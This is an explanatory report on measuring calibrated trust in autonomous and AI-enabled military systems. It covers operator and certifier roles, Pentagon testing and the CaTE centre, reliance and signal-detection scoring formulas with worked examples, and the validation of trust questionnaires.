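# Calibrated Trust in Autonomous Defence Systems: How Operators and Certifiers Can Be Measured and What Shared Case Studies Add

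## What it means to trust an autonomous military system the right amount

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well a machine performs in each set of conditions it faces. Researchers use the term for cockpits, cars and control rooms as well as for weapons. Armed forces care about it because they are buying autonomous systems, which are machines that carry out a delegated task without outside control. Many of these machines use artificial intelligence (AI), often machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data. Others run on rules that programmers wrote by hand. In both cases somebody has to decide how far to depend on the machine, and a wrong decision can kill the wrong people or leave a useful system unused.

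### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A two-person crew might sit in a vehicle behind a ridge and supervise an armed robot on the far side. The robot drives itself and scans the ground with cameras. When its software classifies a figure as an armed enemy, a box appears around the figure on the crew's screen, with a prompt for the gunner to approve or refuse fire. The robot's trustworthiness consists of how often the boxes are right, in what light and at what range, and whether the robot stops when the crew order it to. Trust is the gunner's willingness to depend on the boxes. Reliance is what the gunner then does, whether that is approving or refusing fire, taking over the weapon by hand or switching the robot off.

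A gunner's trust in a robot does not always match the gunner's behaviour. A gunner who trusts the robot may still refuse a box because the rules of engagement require a second look, while one who distrusts it may approve a box because four more are waiting and there is no time to check. Behaviour alone is therefore a poor measure of trust, and questionnaire answers poorly predict what the same person will do under fire.

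The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same distinction. It treats trust as personal, varying with experience, training and personality, and trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Its account of trustworthiness starts with effective performance, followed by safety, security, reliability, availability and ease of maintenance. It also includes three properties that concern people directly: whether they can understand the system, whether it reports problems it cannot handle, and whether they can control it when something else on the list fails. A robot with an excellent hit rate but no warning for a mud-covered lens would score well on effective performance and badly on the other properties.

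Even thorough measurement of a machine does not show how people trust it. Razin and Alexander (2024) wrote *Developing AI Trust* for military testers with this in mind. They define trustworthiness, find the concept too centred on technology to be enough on its own, and then examine how people come to trust.

Over-trust means relying on a system where it is not good enough, and under-trust means refusing to rely on it where it is good enough. One crew can do both in an afternoon, approving the system's boxes in smoke without checking them as they should, then wasting time checking boxes in clear daylight that they could have accepted. The Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 are the usual military example of over-trust.

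A hypothetical example shows why more trust is not always better. Suppose the robot classifies figures correctly 95% of the time in daylight and 60% of the time in smoke, while the crew, judging by eye, are right 80% of the time in either condition. Suppose also that half of all cases occur in daylight and half in smoke.

| What the crew do | Right in daylight | Right in smoke | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
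| Ignore the boxes and judge by eye | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accept every box | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Accept boxes in daylight, judge by eye in smoke | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

Training that persuaded the sceptical crew to accept every box would have raised their trust and made their results worse. In smoke, their error rate would have doubled from 20 to 40 in 100. Warnings that made a trusting crew sceptical would improve results a little overall, but the crew would lose all the benefit of the robot in daylight. Only the crew who change their behaviour with the conditions do better than both, and they can do so only if they know that smoke degrades the robot's performance and can tell when the smoke is thick enough to matter.

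Official language does not always distinguish the right amount of trust from more trust. Mezzacappa and colleagues, who studied soldiers' trust for the Army, quote a 2022 Pentagon tenet that begins "Ensure warfighter trust". Read literally, that is an instruction to raise trust. The methods the tenet lists are better than its slogan, because training, testing, real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback could all teach a crew when to reject the system's output as well as when to accept it. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense warns policymakers about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A programme that took the slogan as its target would run into this problem, since a contractor could raise a trust score with a smoother display and more confident wording, without changing the classifier.

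### Operators and certifiers

The gunner behind the ridge is an operator, a person who uses, supervises or fights alongside the system. Operators judge one case at a time, often in seconds, with the scene in front of them. They may see the result soon afterwards and adjust.

A certifier is a person or board that approves a system for stated uses based on evidence. Certifiers judge a whole range of uses in advance from documents and test data, without seeing the individual engagements. Months may pass before they learn whether they were right, if they ever do. Too much trust from a certifier also has wider effects than a gunner's single bad engagement, because every unit that receives the system gets the same weakness. Crews may then take the approval itself as a reason to trust the system.

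The Department of Defense observes that when a system takes physical action without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester, which makes the certifier's judgement more important. The department wants testing to establish when a system performs well, when it is ineffective or unsafe, and when its performance is uncertain. The uncertain conditions are the hardest for a certifier to deal with. If nobody has tested a robot in snow, calibrated trust means leaving snow out of its approval until somebody has, even if the robot did well in the desert.

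Several bodies do this work in the United States. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, three officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These weapons need a second approval before fielding, for which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The armed services also have their own safety boards and airworthiness authorities, such as the Naval Air Systems Command, which clears Navy and Marine Corps aircraft to fly. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority regulates the airworthiness of crewed and uncrewed military aircraft. An armed drone may need both kinds of approval, because airworthiness authorities judge whether an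 aircraft is safe to fly, while the senior officials who review weapons judge whether they will engage the targets their commanders intend.

Governments have at least acknowledged that both groups need to know a system's limits. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in 2023, calls for training so that personnel who use such systems or approve their use understand what the systems can and cannot do. By September 2025, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia, China and India had not.

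### Levels of human involvement

Testers sort human involvement into three levels. With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person must approve or reject each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. With a human out of the loop, no person oversees the action as it happens. The level depends on the task and the moment, so one machine may pass through all three. The crew's robot has a human in the loop for firing and on the loop for driving, and if the radio link drops while it drives home, the crew are out of the loop. The Department of Defense describes a driverless ground vehicle that navigates clear roads alone, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and signals a remote operator to steer it through. The department asks testers to examine such handovers, including cases where the system needs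 a human to intervene and nobody does.

Over-trust takes a different form at each level. In the loop, operators approve by habit, as when a gunner presses the button without looking at the figure in the box anymore. On the loop, supervisors stop paying attention, which is harder to detect because a supervisor who is rightly leaving the machine alone also does nothing. Out of the loop, the last human decision is whether to send the machine, so calibration depends on the commander who launches it and the certifier who told the commander what it could do.

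### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system. It is meant to find faults, check the design against its requirements and give certifiers their first evidence. For the armed robot, testers might score the classifier on stored images, then again on the vehicle with the cameras shaking. The Department of Defense compares this to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test alone and then in flight. The department's policy starts this work while officials are writing the requirements, because a requirement that nobody can test is of little use later. The department's companion *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust among the areas that developmental testing should cover, beside human-machine teaming and emergent behaviour, and argues that early testing avoids costly rework. The argument is sound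 for displays in particular, because a display that misleads crews is much cheaper to change on a prototype than on a fleet.

Operational testing puts the system in the hands of real users under realistic conditions, with tired soldiers, bad weather and an opposing force that tries to fool the cameras. It is a better way to learn whether operators' trust is calibrated, because engineers at a test range know the machine too well to stand in for a gunner. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports independently on the results. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, warned that the department was pushing out many of that office's most experienced civilian testers and support contractors. Both men had directed the office and may be expected to defend it, but the proposed budget also cuts operational testing. The Department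 of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) requested $112 million for the operational test account in its *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026), down from $336 million in fiscal 2026.

The boundary between the two kinds of testing is also becoming less clear. Developers now release software updates in short cycles, and the Department of Defense wants contractor, developmental and operational testing to overlap and to continue after a unit has received the system. Frequent updates also affect calibration, because a gunner who learned the robot's weaknesses in March may be supervising different software in June with the same habits.

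### Where the subject came from

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, did much to put trust on the military agenda. Its 2012 study of autonomy reported that operators and commanders doubted whether autonomous functions would work as intended, and that these doubts were an obstacle to using them. In 2015 the Pentagon's research plan for autonomy listed calibrated trust as a technical challenge, which made users' reluctance a problem for engineers and psychologists to work on. The board's 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy* returned to the subject and examined testing closely. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the study's conclusion that conventional test capabilities were "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". An earlier Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems had judged the existing ranges adequate only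 for systems with very limited autonomy. Operators and certifiers cannot calibrate their trust in a system if testers cannot establish how trustworthy it is.

In 2023 the Pentagon's research office and the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). According to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were then no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems. CaTE was to develop them, along with methods for producing the evidence that certifiers need. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official who sponsored the centre, also promised case studies of people working with AI in live and simulated settings. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI*, she described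 a progression from tabletop exercises to simulations and said that trust evolves when soldiers train together. In her later slides, *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, Sablon (2025) presents the centre as an engineering approach to building trust with the operator during design and testing, and insists that it include training.

The centre's main public product is a guidebook for people who develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. The Software Engineering Institute published the guidebook, by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice, on April 11, 2025. Its recommendations cover development, testing, evaluation, verification (checking that engineers built the system to specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). They address system reliability and operator trust together, and treat ethics and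 calibrated trust as matters for designers as well as testers. Companion guides cover the design of human-machine teams and test strategies for the human side of AI systems. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), published in August 2025, gives practical guidance to teams selecting and preparing data.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon still funds the centre in 2026. The centre began with about $20 million, and Sablon was confident of keeping it running through fiscal 2024 but only hoped for money in the 2025 budget. Carnegie Mellon University still described it as funded by the Department of Defense in September 2024. The reports of 2025 suggest that work continued after that, though reports often appear months after the work is done. In June 2025 the Pentagon renewed its contract for the Software Engineering Institute for five years, according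 to Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, but that contract covers the whole institute and does not guarantee funding for the centre.

In November 2025 the Pentagon cut its list of critical technology areas from 14 to six, and the centre's sponsor, Sablon's "trusted AI and autonomy" area, lost its separate place on the list. According to DefenseScoop, a new area called applied artificial intelligence could absorb its work. AIP reported that the directors of the old areas would stay in the research office. These changes do not amount to a decision to close the centre, but they also give it no budget.

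The administration, by contrast, wants to spend more on the weapons themselves. It has asked for $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, up from $225 million this year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). At the same Senate hearing, the department's research chief, Emil Michael, agreed that its policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". In October 2026 the leaders of Project Agincourt, a new effort to speed up adoption of autonomous systems, wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Field evidence would help correct a certifier who has read only reports.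 But combat results arrive after somebody has approved the system for combat, and a competition can rank two robots without anyone recording whether their crews accepted the right boxes.

That record would require agreed measures, which the Department of Defense does not yet have. In its September 2025 guidebook, the department concedes that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Civilian research has a similar weakness. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed experiments on trust calibration and found that researchers' methods of measuring it often limited what they could conclude about the remedies they tested. A board reviewing the armed robot today can ask for its error rate by light, range and weather and expect a figure, but there is no equally settled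 measure of whether the crew will notice the smoke.

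## How calibration is scored

Most attempts to measure whether operators' trust matches a machine's abilities go back to *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. The review describes how well trust and ability match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Earlier researchers had already used the terms calibration and resolution, but Lee and See brought the ideas into one account, with a graph that plots trust against capability.

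### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The graph has no numbers, but a tester can derive simple formulas from the definitions after putting trust and capability on the same scale. Let C be the share of cases the machine gets right in a given condition, and T the share the operator expects it to get right.

Calibration is the correspondence between the two:

calibration gap = T − C

A positive gap means over-trust and a negative gap means under-trust. A gunner who expects the robot to be right 90% of the time in smoke, when it is right only 60%, has a gap of 30 points. An average over several conditions should use the absolute value of each gap, because otherwise over-trust in smoke cancels out under-trust in daylight.

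Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. For two conditions:

resolution = (T₁ − T₂) ÷ (C₁ − C₂)

A resolution of 1 means that trust changes as much as capability does. The robot is right 95% of the time in daylight and 60% in smoke, a drop of 35 points. If the gunner expects it to be right 80% of the time in daylight and 75% in smoke, trust drops by 5 points, so resolution is 5/35, or about 0.14.

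Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a crew trusts the robot's driving and its target classification separately. With high temporal specificity, the crew's trust follows the machine's ability as circumstances change. The same kind of ratio serves for both:

functional specificity = (T driving − T classifying) ÷ (C driving − C classifying)

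temporal specificity = (T later − T earlier) ÷ (C later − C earlier)

A crew has low functional specificity if they trust the robot's detection boxes because they have watched it drive faultlessly for a month. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, argues that a team performs worse when its human members misjudge which tasks the machine is good for, and that complex teamwork gives them more opportunities to misjudge.

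C comes from test records, and T usually comes from asking people, by questionnaire or as a direct estimate. A certifier's forecasts can be compared with test records in the same way. Researchers often ask only once, about the system as a whole. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on explainable AI, objects that calibration is a relation between trust and capability and that it changes as people learn. A single value of T is also not enough to calculate resolution or specificity.

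### Scoring what operators accept

Because T is hard to get, many researchers score behaviour instead. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different ideas which researchers measure in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the advice. The basic scores are two error rates:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

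under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Neither the over-reliance rate nor the under-reliance rate means much without the other. An operator who accepts every recommendation, for example, has an under-reliance rate of zero. Yet *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance.

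Both rates require a known right answer for every trial, so they can't be calculated from a log of button presses alone. Simpler measures avoid that requirement. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions that match the machine's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the machine's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that a measure such as the switch fraction describes how people rely on a machine, but not whether they should have.

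Other measures also need the operator's own answer before the advice appears. If a gunner already thinks a figure is hostile and the box agrees, the gunner's approval is no evidence of reliance, a point that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes about all cases of initial agreement. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a pair of scores that count only disagreements:

relative AI reliance = times the operator switched to right advice ÷ times the operator was wrong and the advice right

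relative self-reliance = times the operator kept a right answer ÷ times the operator was right and the advice wrong

Ten of the 22 experiments used relative AI reliance, and 20 asked people to decide once before the advice and again after it. This procedure works better in a laboratory than in the field because it adds a step that the fielded weapon does not have, and a gunner who has already committed to an answer may treat the advice differently.

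Signal detection theory separates two things that an error rate mixes up: whether operators can tell right advice from wrong, and whether they lean towards accepting advice in general. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count acceptance of right advice as a hit and acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. The formulas are:

sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

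bias c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the operator accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means the operator leans towards rejecting it. Leaning towards accepting advice helps when the machine is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the machine is less accurate.

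Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which indicate weak discrimination and a marked preference for one's own opinion. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases overall, this preference led to many errors. None of the datasets is military, and a gunner with seconds to decide may well favour the AI's advice instead.

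The same formulas can score an operator's judgement of the target, with "hostile" as the signal. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but people who saw recommendations said yes on less evidence than people who worked unaided. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as the unaided group. The participants were members of the public doing 20 puzzles each, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about soldiers. A weapons trial that recorded only the percentage of correct answers could still miss a similar shift, in which operators miss fewer threats but wrongly engage more targets.

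### A worked example with 200 contacts

Suppose a machine labels 200 radar contacts as hostile or not hostile, 100 in clear conditions and 100 in clutter, where stray echoes hide the target. It is as accurate as the robot, labelling 95 correctly in clear conditions and 60 in clutter, or 77.5% overall. Because there are only two labels, an operator who rejects one chooses the other. The table compares four operators, assuming that those who accept a fixed share of labels choose which to accept at random within each condition, and that operators' own errors are independent of the machine's.

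| What the operator does | Wrong labels accepted (of 45) | Right labels rejected (of 155) | d′ | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 77.5% of labels everywhere | 34.9 | 34.9 | 0 | about 70 |
| Accepts 95% in the clear and 60% in clutter | 28.75 | 28.75 | 0.54 | 57.5 |
| Accepts every label | 45 | 0 | undefined | 45 |
| Accepts in the clear, uses own 75%-accurate judgement in clutter | 15 | 15 | 1.73 | 30 |

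The operator who accepts 77.5% of labels everywhere matches the machine's average reliability. In the clear, this operator accepts about 4 of the 5 wrong labels and rejects about 21 of the 95 right ones. In clutter, the operator accepts 31 wrong labels and rejects 13.5 right ones. If a tester used the acceptance rate as a stand-in for trust, the average gap would be zero and the operator would look perfectly calibrated, even though resolution is also zero because the operator behaves the same way in both conditions.

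Accepting 95% of labels in the clear and 60% in clutter removes the gap in each condition and raises resolution to 1, but it produces 12.5 more errors than accepting every label. The operator knows how often the machine fails in clutter but not when, and so rejects 40 labels there, of which 24 were right. A 60% chance that a label is right is a reason to accept every such label unless the operator has a more accurate alternative, such as their own judgement if it is right 75% of the time. Relying well on the machine therefore depends on comparing its accuracy with that of the alternative, and calibrated trust covers only the machine's accuracy.

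*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bases its scoring on that comparison. If the operator is also 75% accurate in clear conditions, working alone would produce 50 errors. The machine alone makes 45 and the best mixture of the two makes 30, so teamwork can prevent at most 15 of the machine's errors. Guo and colleagues divide any shortfall from the best mixture into reliance loss, from accepting too much or too little advice, and discrimination loss, from accepting the wrong pieces of it. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants accepted somewhat too much advice, but this caused little loss, and most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

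The distinction affects what a programme should do about a poor score. Telling the operator who accepts 77.5% everywhere to accept only 70% would raise the errors from about 70 to 78. The operator instead needs a way to recognise clutter.

Laboratory evidence suggests that few people would reach 30 errors without training or a better display. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people judged whether images of dots were mainly blue or orange, with help from an aid that was 93% reliable. Their sensitivity came closest to the two least efficient of seven statistical models of how a person might combine the aid's judgement with their own. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. They found that the two more reliable aids improved discrimination, but the 60% aid, which was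 about as reliable as the machine in clutter, did not.

### When one error costs more than the other

So far every error has counted the same. In practice a wrong engagement may kill civilians or a friendly aircrew, and a missed threat may sink the ship. Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, given the machine's label and everything else the operator knows. Let W be the cost of a wrong engagement and M the cost of a missed threat. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and holding fire has an expected cost of p × M, so the operator should fire only when

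p > W ÷ (W + M)

The threshold is 50% if a wrong engagement and a missed threat are equally bad. It rises to 80% if a wrong engagement is four times as bad as a missed threat, and falls to 20% if a missed threat is four times as bad as a wrong engagement.

Suppose half the contacts are hostile and the machine errs equally often in both directions. A contact labelled "hostile" then has a 95% chance of being a real threat in the clear and a 60% chance in clutter, while one labelled "not hostile" in clutter still has a 40% chance. At the 80% threshold, an operator relying on the machine alone should act on "hostile" only in the clear and can accept "not hostile" in both conditions. At the 20% threshold, the operator should act on "hostile" in both conditions and reject "not hostile" in clutter. A single acceptance rate no longer describes good reliance, because the right response depends on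 which label the machine has given.

Poor advice can also be useful when one kind of error matters more than the other. If both count equally, the 75%-accurate operator gains nothing from the machine in clutter. If a wrong engagement counts as 4 and a missed threat as 1, the threshold for firing is an 80% probability that the contact is hostile. The operator's own "hostile" judgement does not reach that threshold, but an independent "hostile" classification from the machine raises the probability to about 82%. Firing only when both agree reduces wrong engagements from 12.5 to 5 per 100 contacts and increases missed threats from 12.5 to 27.5. Total errors rise from 25 to 32.5, but the weighted total falls from 62.5 to 47.5.

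These figures change again if hostile contacts are rare. When only one contact in 20 is hostile, a machine that correctly labels 95% of hostile contacts and 95% of non-hostile ones produces as many false "hostile" labels as true ones. An operator who reads "95% accurate" as "95% likely to be hostile" would trust the label far too much, because the actual likelihood is 50%.

Experimenters can build such penalties into a trial with points. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, used a scoring system to make people in a simulated baggage search cautious, neutral or ready to raise an alarm, and paired them with aids prone either to misses or to false alarms. People did not tend to agree with the aid whose bias matched their own, so a designer should not assume that tuning a machine to the crew's orders will make the crew rely on it. Knocton,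 Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used a task closer to military work, an underwater mine search, in which they varied the false-alarm rate of a target recognition system and told users about it. In either kind of trial, somebody has to set W and M beforehand, and for a weapon that decision belongs more to commanders and policymakers than to testers.

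### Rare failures, missing answers and changing software

Operators are hard to test on a reliable machine because it seldom fails. In clear conditions, the example machine errs in only five of every 100 cases, so a tester has only five chances to see whether the operator catches a mistake. An operator who misses 45% of the machine's errors would still catch all five about one time in 20.

Small samples can also produce rates of 0 or 100%, for which d′ has no finite value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds one half to the count of hits or false alarms and one to the number of trials. For the operator who accepts every label, this correction gives a d′ of 0.43, even though that operator has no ability to discriminate. Berger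 and colleagues' averages give about the same d′ for people who had some real ability. The raw counts should therefore appear beside any such score.

Testers can plant extra failures, but then operators learn to work with a less reliable machine than the one they will use in combat. Operators may also behave differently because they know somebody is watching. Tate describes AI for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in clinics without improving detection. Researchers attributed the poorer clinical results to this laboratory effect.

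In combat, the correct answer is often never established. The wreckage may go unexamined, and a contact that the crew let go may never be identified. Investigators are more likely to investigate a friendly aircraft shot down than a threat that turned away, so field records will probably show over-reliance more readily than under-reliance. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, add that commanders work with incomplete information that an adversary may be manipulating.

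They also point out that testers can calibrate an operator's reliance only against a defined baseline of performance. A software update changes that baseline. If an update raised the machine's accuracy in clutter from 60% to 85%, the operator who used their own judgement there would make 25 errors per 100 labels, compared with 15 from accepting the machine's labels, and so would be under-relying. Reliance on agentic systems, which pursue goals over many steps with tools and memory, is even harder to calibrate because stored memory can alter their behaviour without a declared update. Testers should record the software version and date with any calibration score.

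Several recent proposals try to improve on these measures. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) defines a "trust calibration distance" as the reward a team could have earned with the best possible decisions minus the reward it did earn. With one point per correct label, the distance in the 200-contact example is the number of errors. Even an operator who makes the best use of the available information scores 30 instead of zero, so the measure penalises mistakes that nobody could have foreseen. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is fairer in this respect. Henrique and Santos can compute their distance only after the outcomes are known. They also trained an algorithm to estimate in advance whose opinion to follow. It raised rewards by 10 to 38% on three existing datasets, but they have not yet tried it on people making live decisions.

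Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, attempted to measure the gap while people work. Their software estimates a user's trust and a chatbot's trustworthiness, and intervenes when the difference passes a threshold. Over 144 recorded steps in hiring, finance and legal tasks, it responded to changes in trust as they had intended, but they found that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the task. The software also failed to respond more strictly to riskier work, although its thresholds were meant to make it do so. They trace both faults to their decision to compare two single numbers, and the 77.5% average has the same weakness in another form.

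Most of these scores assume that an operator accepts or rejects one piece of advice with one right answer, which fits a gunner's box better than a staff officer's plan drafted with generative AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a reliance measure for generative tools and sets a danger level at the point where users no longer understand enough of what they have made. The measure's correlation with users' understanding was weak at −0.145, though stronger than the −0.101 of the best rival measure. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on measures even for simple accept-or-reject tasks, and 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used lay people or crowd workers.

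## Measuring operators' trust with questionnaires and behaviour

To score calibration, a tester needs a measure of the operator's trust, which most researchers get from a questionnaire. Razin and Alexander report more than 60 trust surveys for automation, robots and computers, and warn that how well these have been validated varies widely. Researchers can also watch what operators do, listen to how they talk or record their heart rate, but factors other than trust affect all of these signals.

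### How researchers build and check a trust scale

A trust scale is a set of statements about a machine, called items, that people rate with numbers. Researchers reverse the ratings of items that express distrust, then average all the ratings. The most widely used scale comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 report for the US Air Force by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues that was later published in a journal in 2000.

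Earlier questionnaires rested on their designers' theories of trust, so Jian and colleagues built theirs from words related to trust instead. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of 138 words had to do with trust and wrote descriptions that supplied more words. Another 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of about −0.95, and the researchers concluded that distrust is the low end of trust. Then 30 students, ten of whom were asked to think about machines, compared the 30 words most strongly related to trust or distrust, pair by pair. From the resulting groups of similar words, the researchers wrote 12 statements, five about distrust ("The system is deceptive") and seven about trust ("I am confident in the system"), which people rate from 1 to 7. The statement "The system is reliable"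 is based on a group of words that included "honesty", "friendship" and "love".

Nobody in these three experiments rated an actual machine. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires on human-robot interaction (HRI), also object that the researchers didn't report how they turned the words they tested into the statements they published. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed", and sensibly suggested validating it by making a system worse while people are using it and checking whether their ratings and their use of it fall together.

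Validation usually begins with internal consistency, meaning whether answers to the items agree with one another. The standard figure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r, its simplest form is:

alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.94 for the 12-item Jian scale, which corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.57. Three items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of only 0.80, so the scale's high alpha is partly due to its length. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust, because twelve questions about whether a gunner likes the robot would also correlate with one another.

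Researchers next use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 completed Jian questionnaires from 91 people in six Army experiments. They found two related factors, trust and distrust, and concluded that researchers should consider them separately. A single average can mislead because a gunner who rates every trust item 6 and every distrust item 7 scores 3.9 overall once the distrust items are reverse-scored, about the same as a gunner with no strong feelings. In one of the experiments, with 20 participants, the trust items tracked how reliable people thought the software was in all four trials, while the distrust items did so in only one.

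Wright and colleagues discarded another 101 questionnaires before the analysis, some because they were incomplete and others because the person gave the same answer to all 12 items. Several of the experiments asked people the same questions many times. Testers who question tired soldiers repeatedly can expect to discard some questionnaires for the same reasons.

A scale can pass both checks without being related to anything outside itself. The 2025 validation tested for this by having 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Jian scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well, a very large difference, and they predicted whether people said they would use the system. A three-item version gave similar results in further studies and would be easier to use in the middle of a task.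 But these participants only read about a system and said whether they would use it, without having to depend on one.

### Three scales compared

Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2016) is specifically for robots. She began with 172 candidate items and cut them to 40 with the help of experts. People estimate what percentage of the time the robot will be, for example, "dependable", "reliable", "unresponsive" or "friendly", and the average is a score from 0 to 100%. The score resembles the T in the calibration formulas, but it mixes reliability with friendliness and being "part of the team". A gunner could reasonably rate an armed robot at 95% for "reliable" and 0% for "friendly". Reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) add that Schaefer did not define trust, and that she described a 14-item short version but marked only 11 items.

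Wojton, Porter and colleagues published the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. It came out of defence testing, and most of the team had worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon. Four of its nine items concern understanding ("I understand the system's limitations") and five concern performance ("The system performs consistently"). The two sets of items formed separate factors in both a military-affiliated and a civilian sample, and scores predicted people's answers on related questionnaires.

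| | Jian scale | Trust Perception Scale-HRI | TOAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 12 | 40, or 14 in the short version | 9 |
| What people rate | Trust and distrust of a system | How often a robot will show various qualities | Their understanding of a system and its performance |
| Answers | 1 to 7 | 0 to 100% | 1 to 7 |
| Validation | Two factors; scores respond to described performance and predict intentions | Expert selection of items, then two validation experiments | Two factors in military-affiliated and civilian samples; scores predict answers on related questionnaires |
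| Main weakness | One average hides the difference between trust and distrust | Social qualities count towards the score | Users report their own understanding, which may be wrong |

TOAST is probably the best of the three for a weapons trial, because it is short and because low scores on understanding and on performance call for different remedies. But it did poorly when tested against real choices. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) had 294 online workers sort pictures of live cartridges from empty casings, with optional help from software that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. Participants first chose case by case whether to let the software decide. They then chose for four cases at a time, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each error. They answered the TOAST items before training and after each phase.

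In the first phase, scores fell among users of the 60% software and stayed level among users of the 90% software, as they should have. In the second phase, scores fell by similar amounts in both groups, although neither version had changed. Final scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how people changed their choices in response to the penalties.

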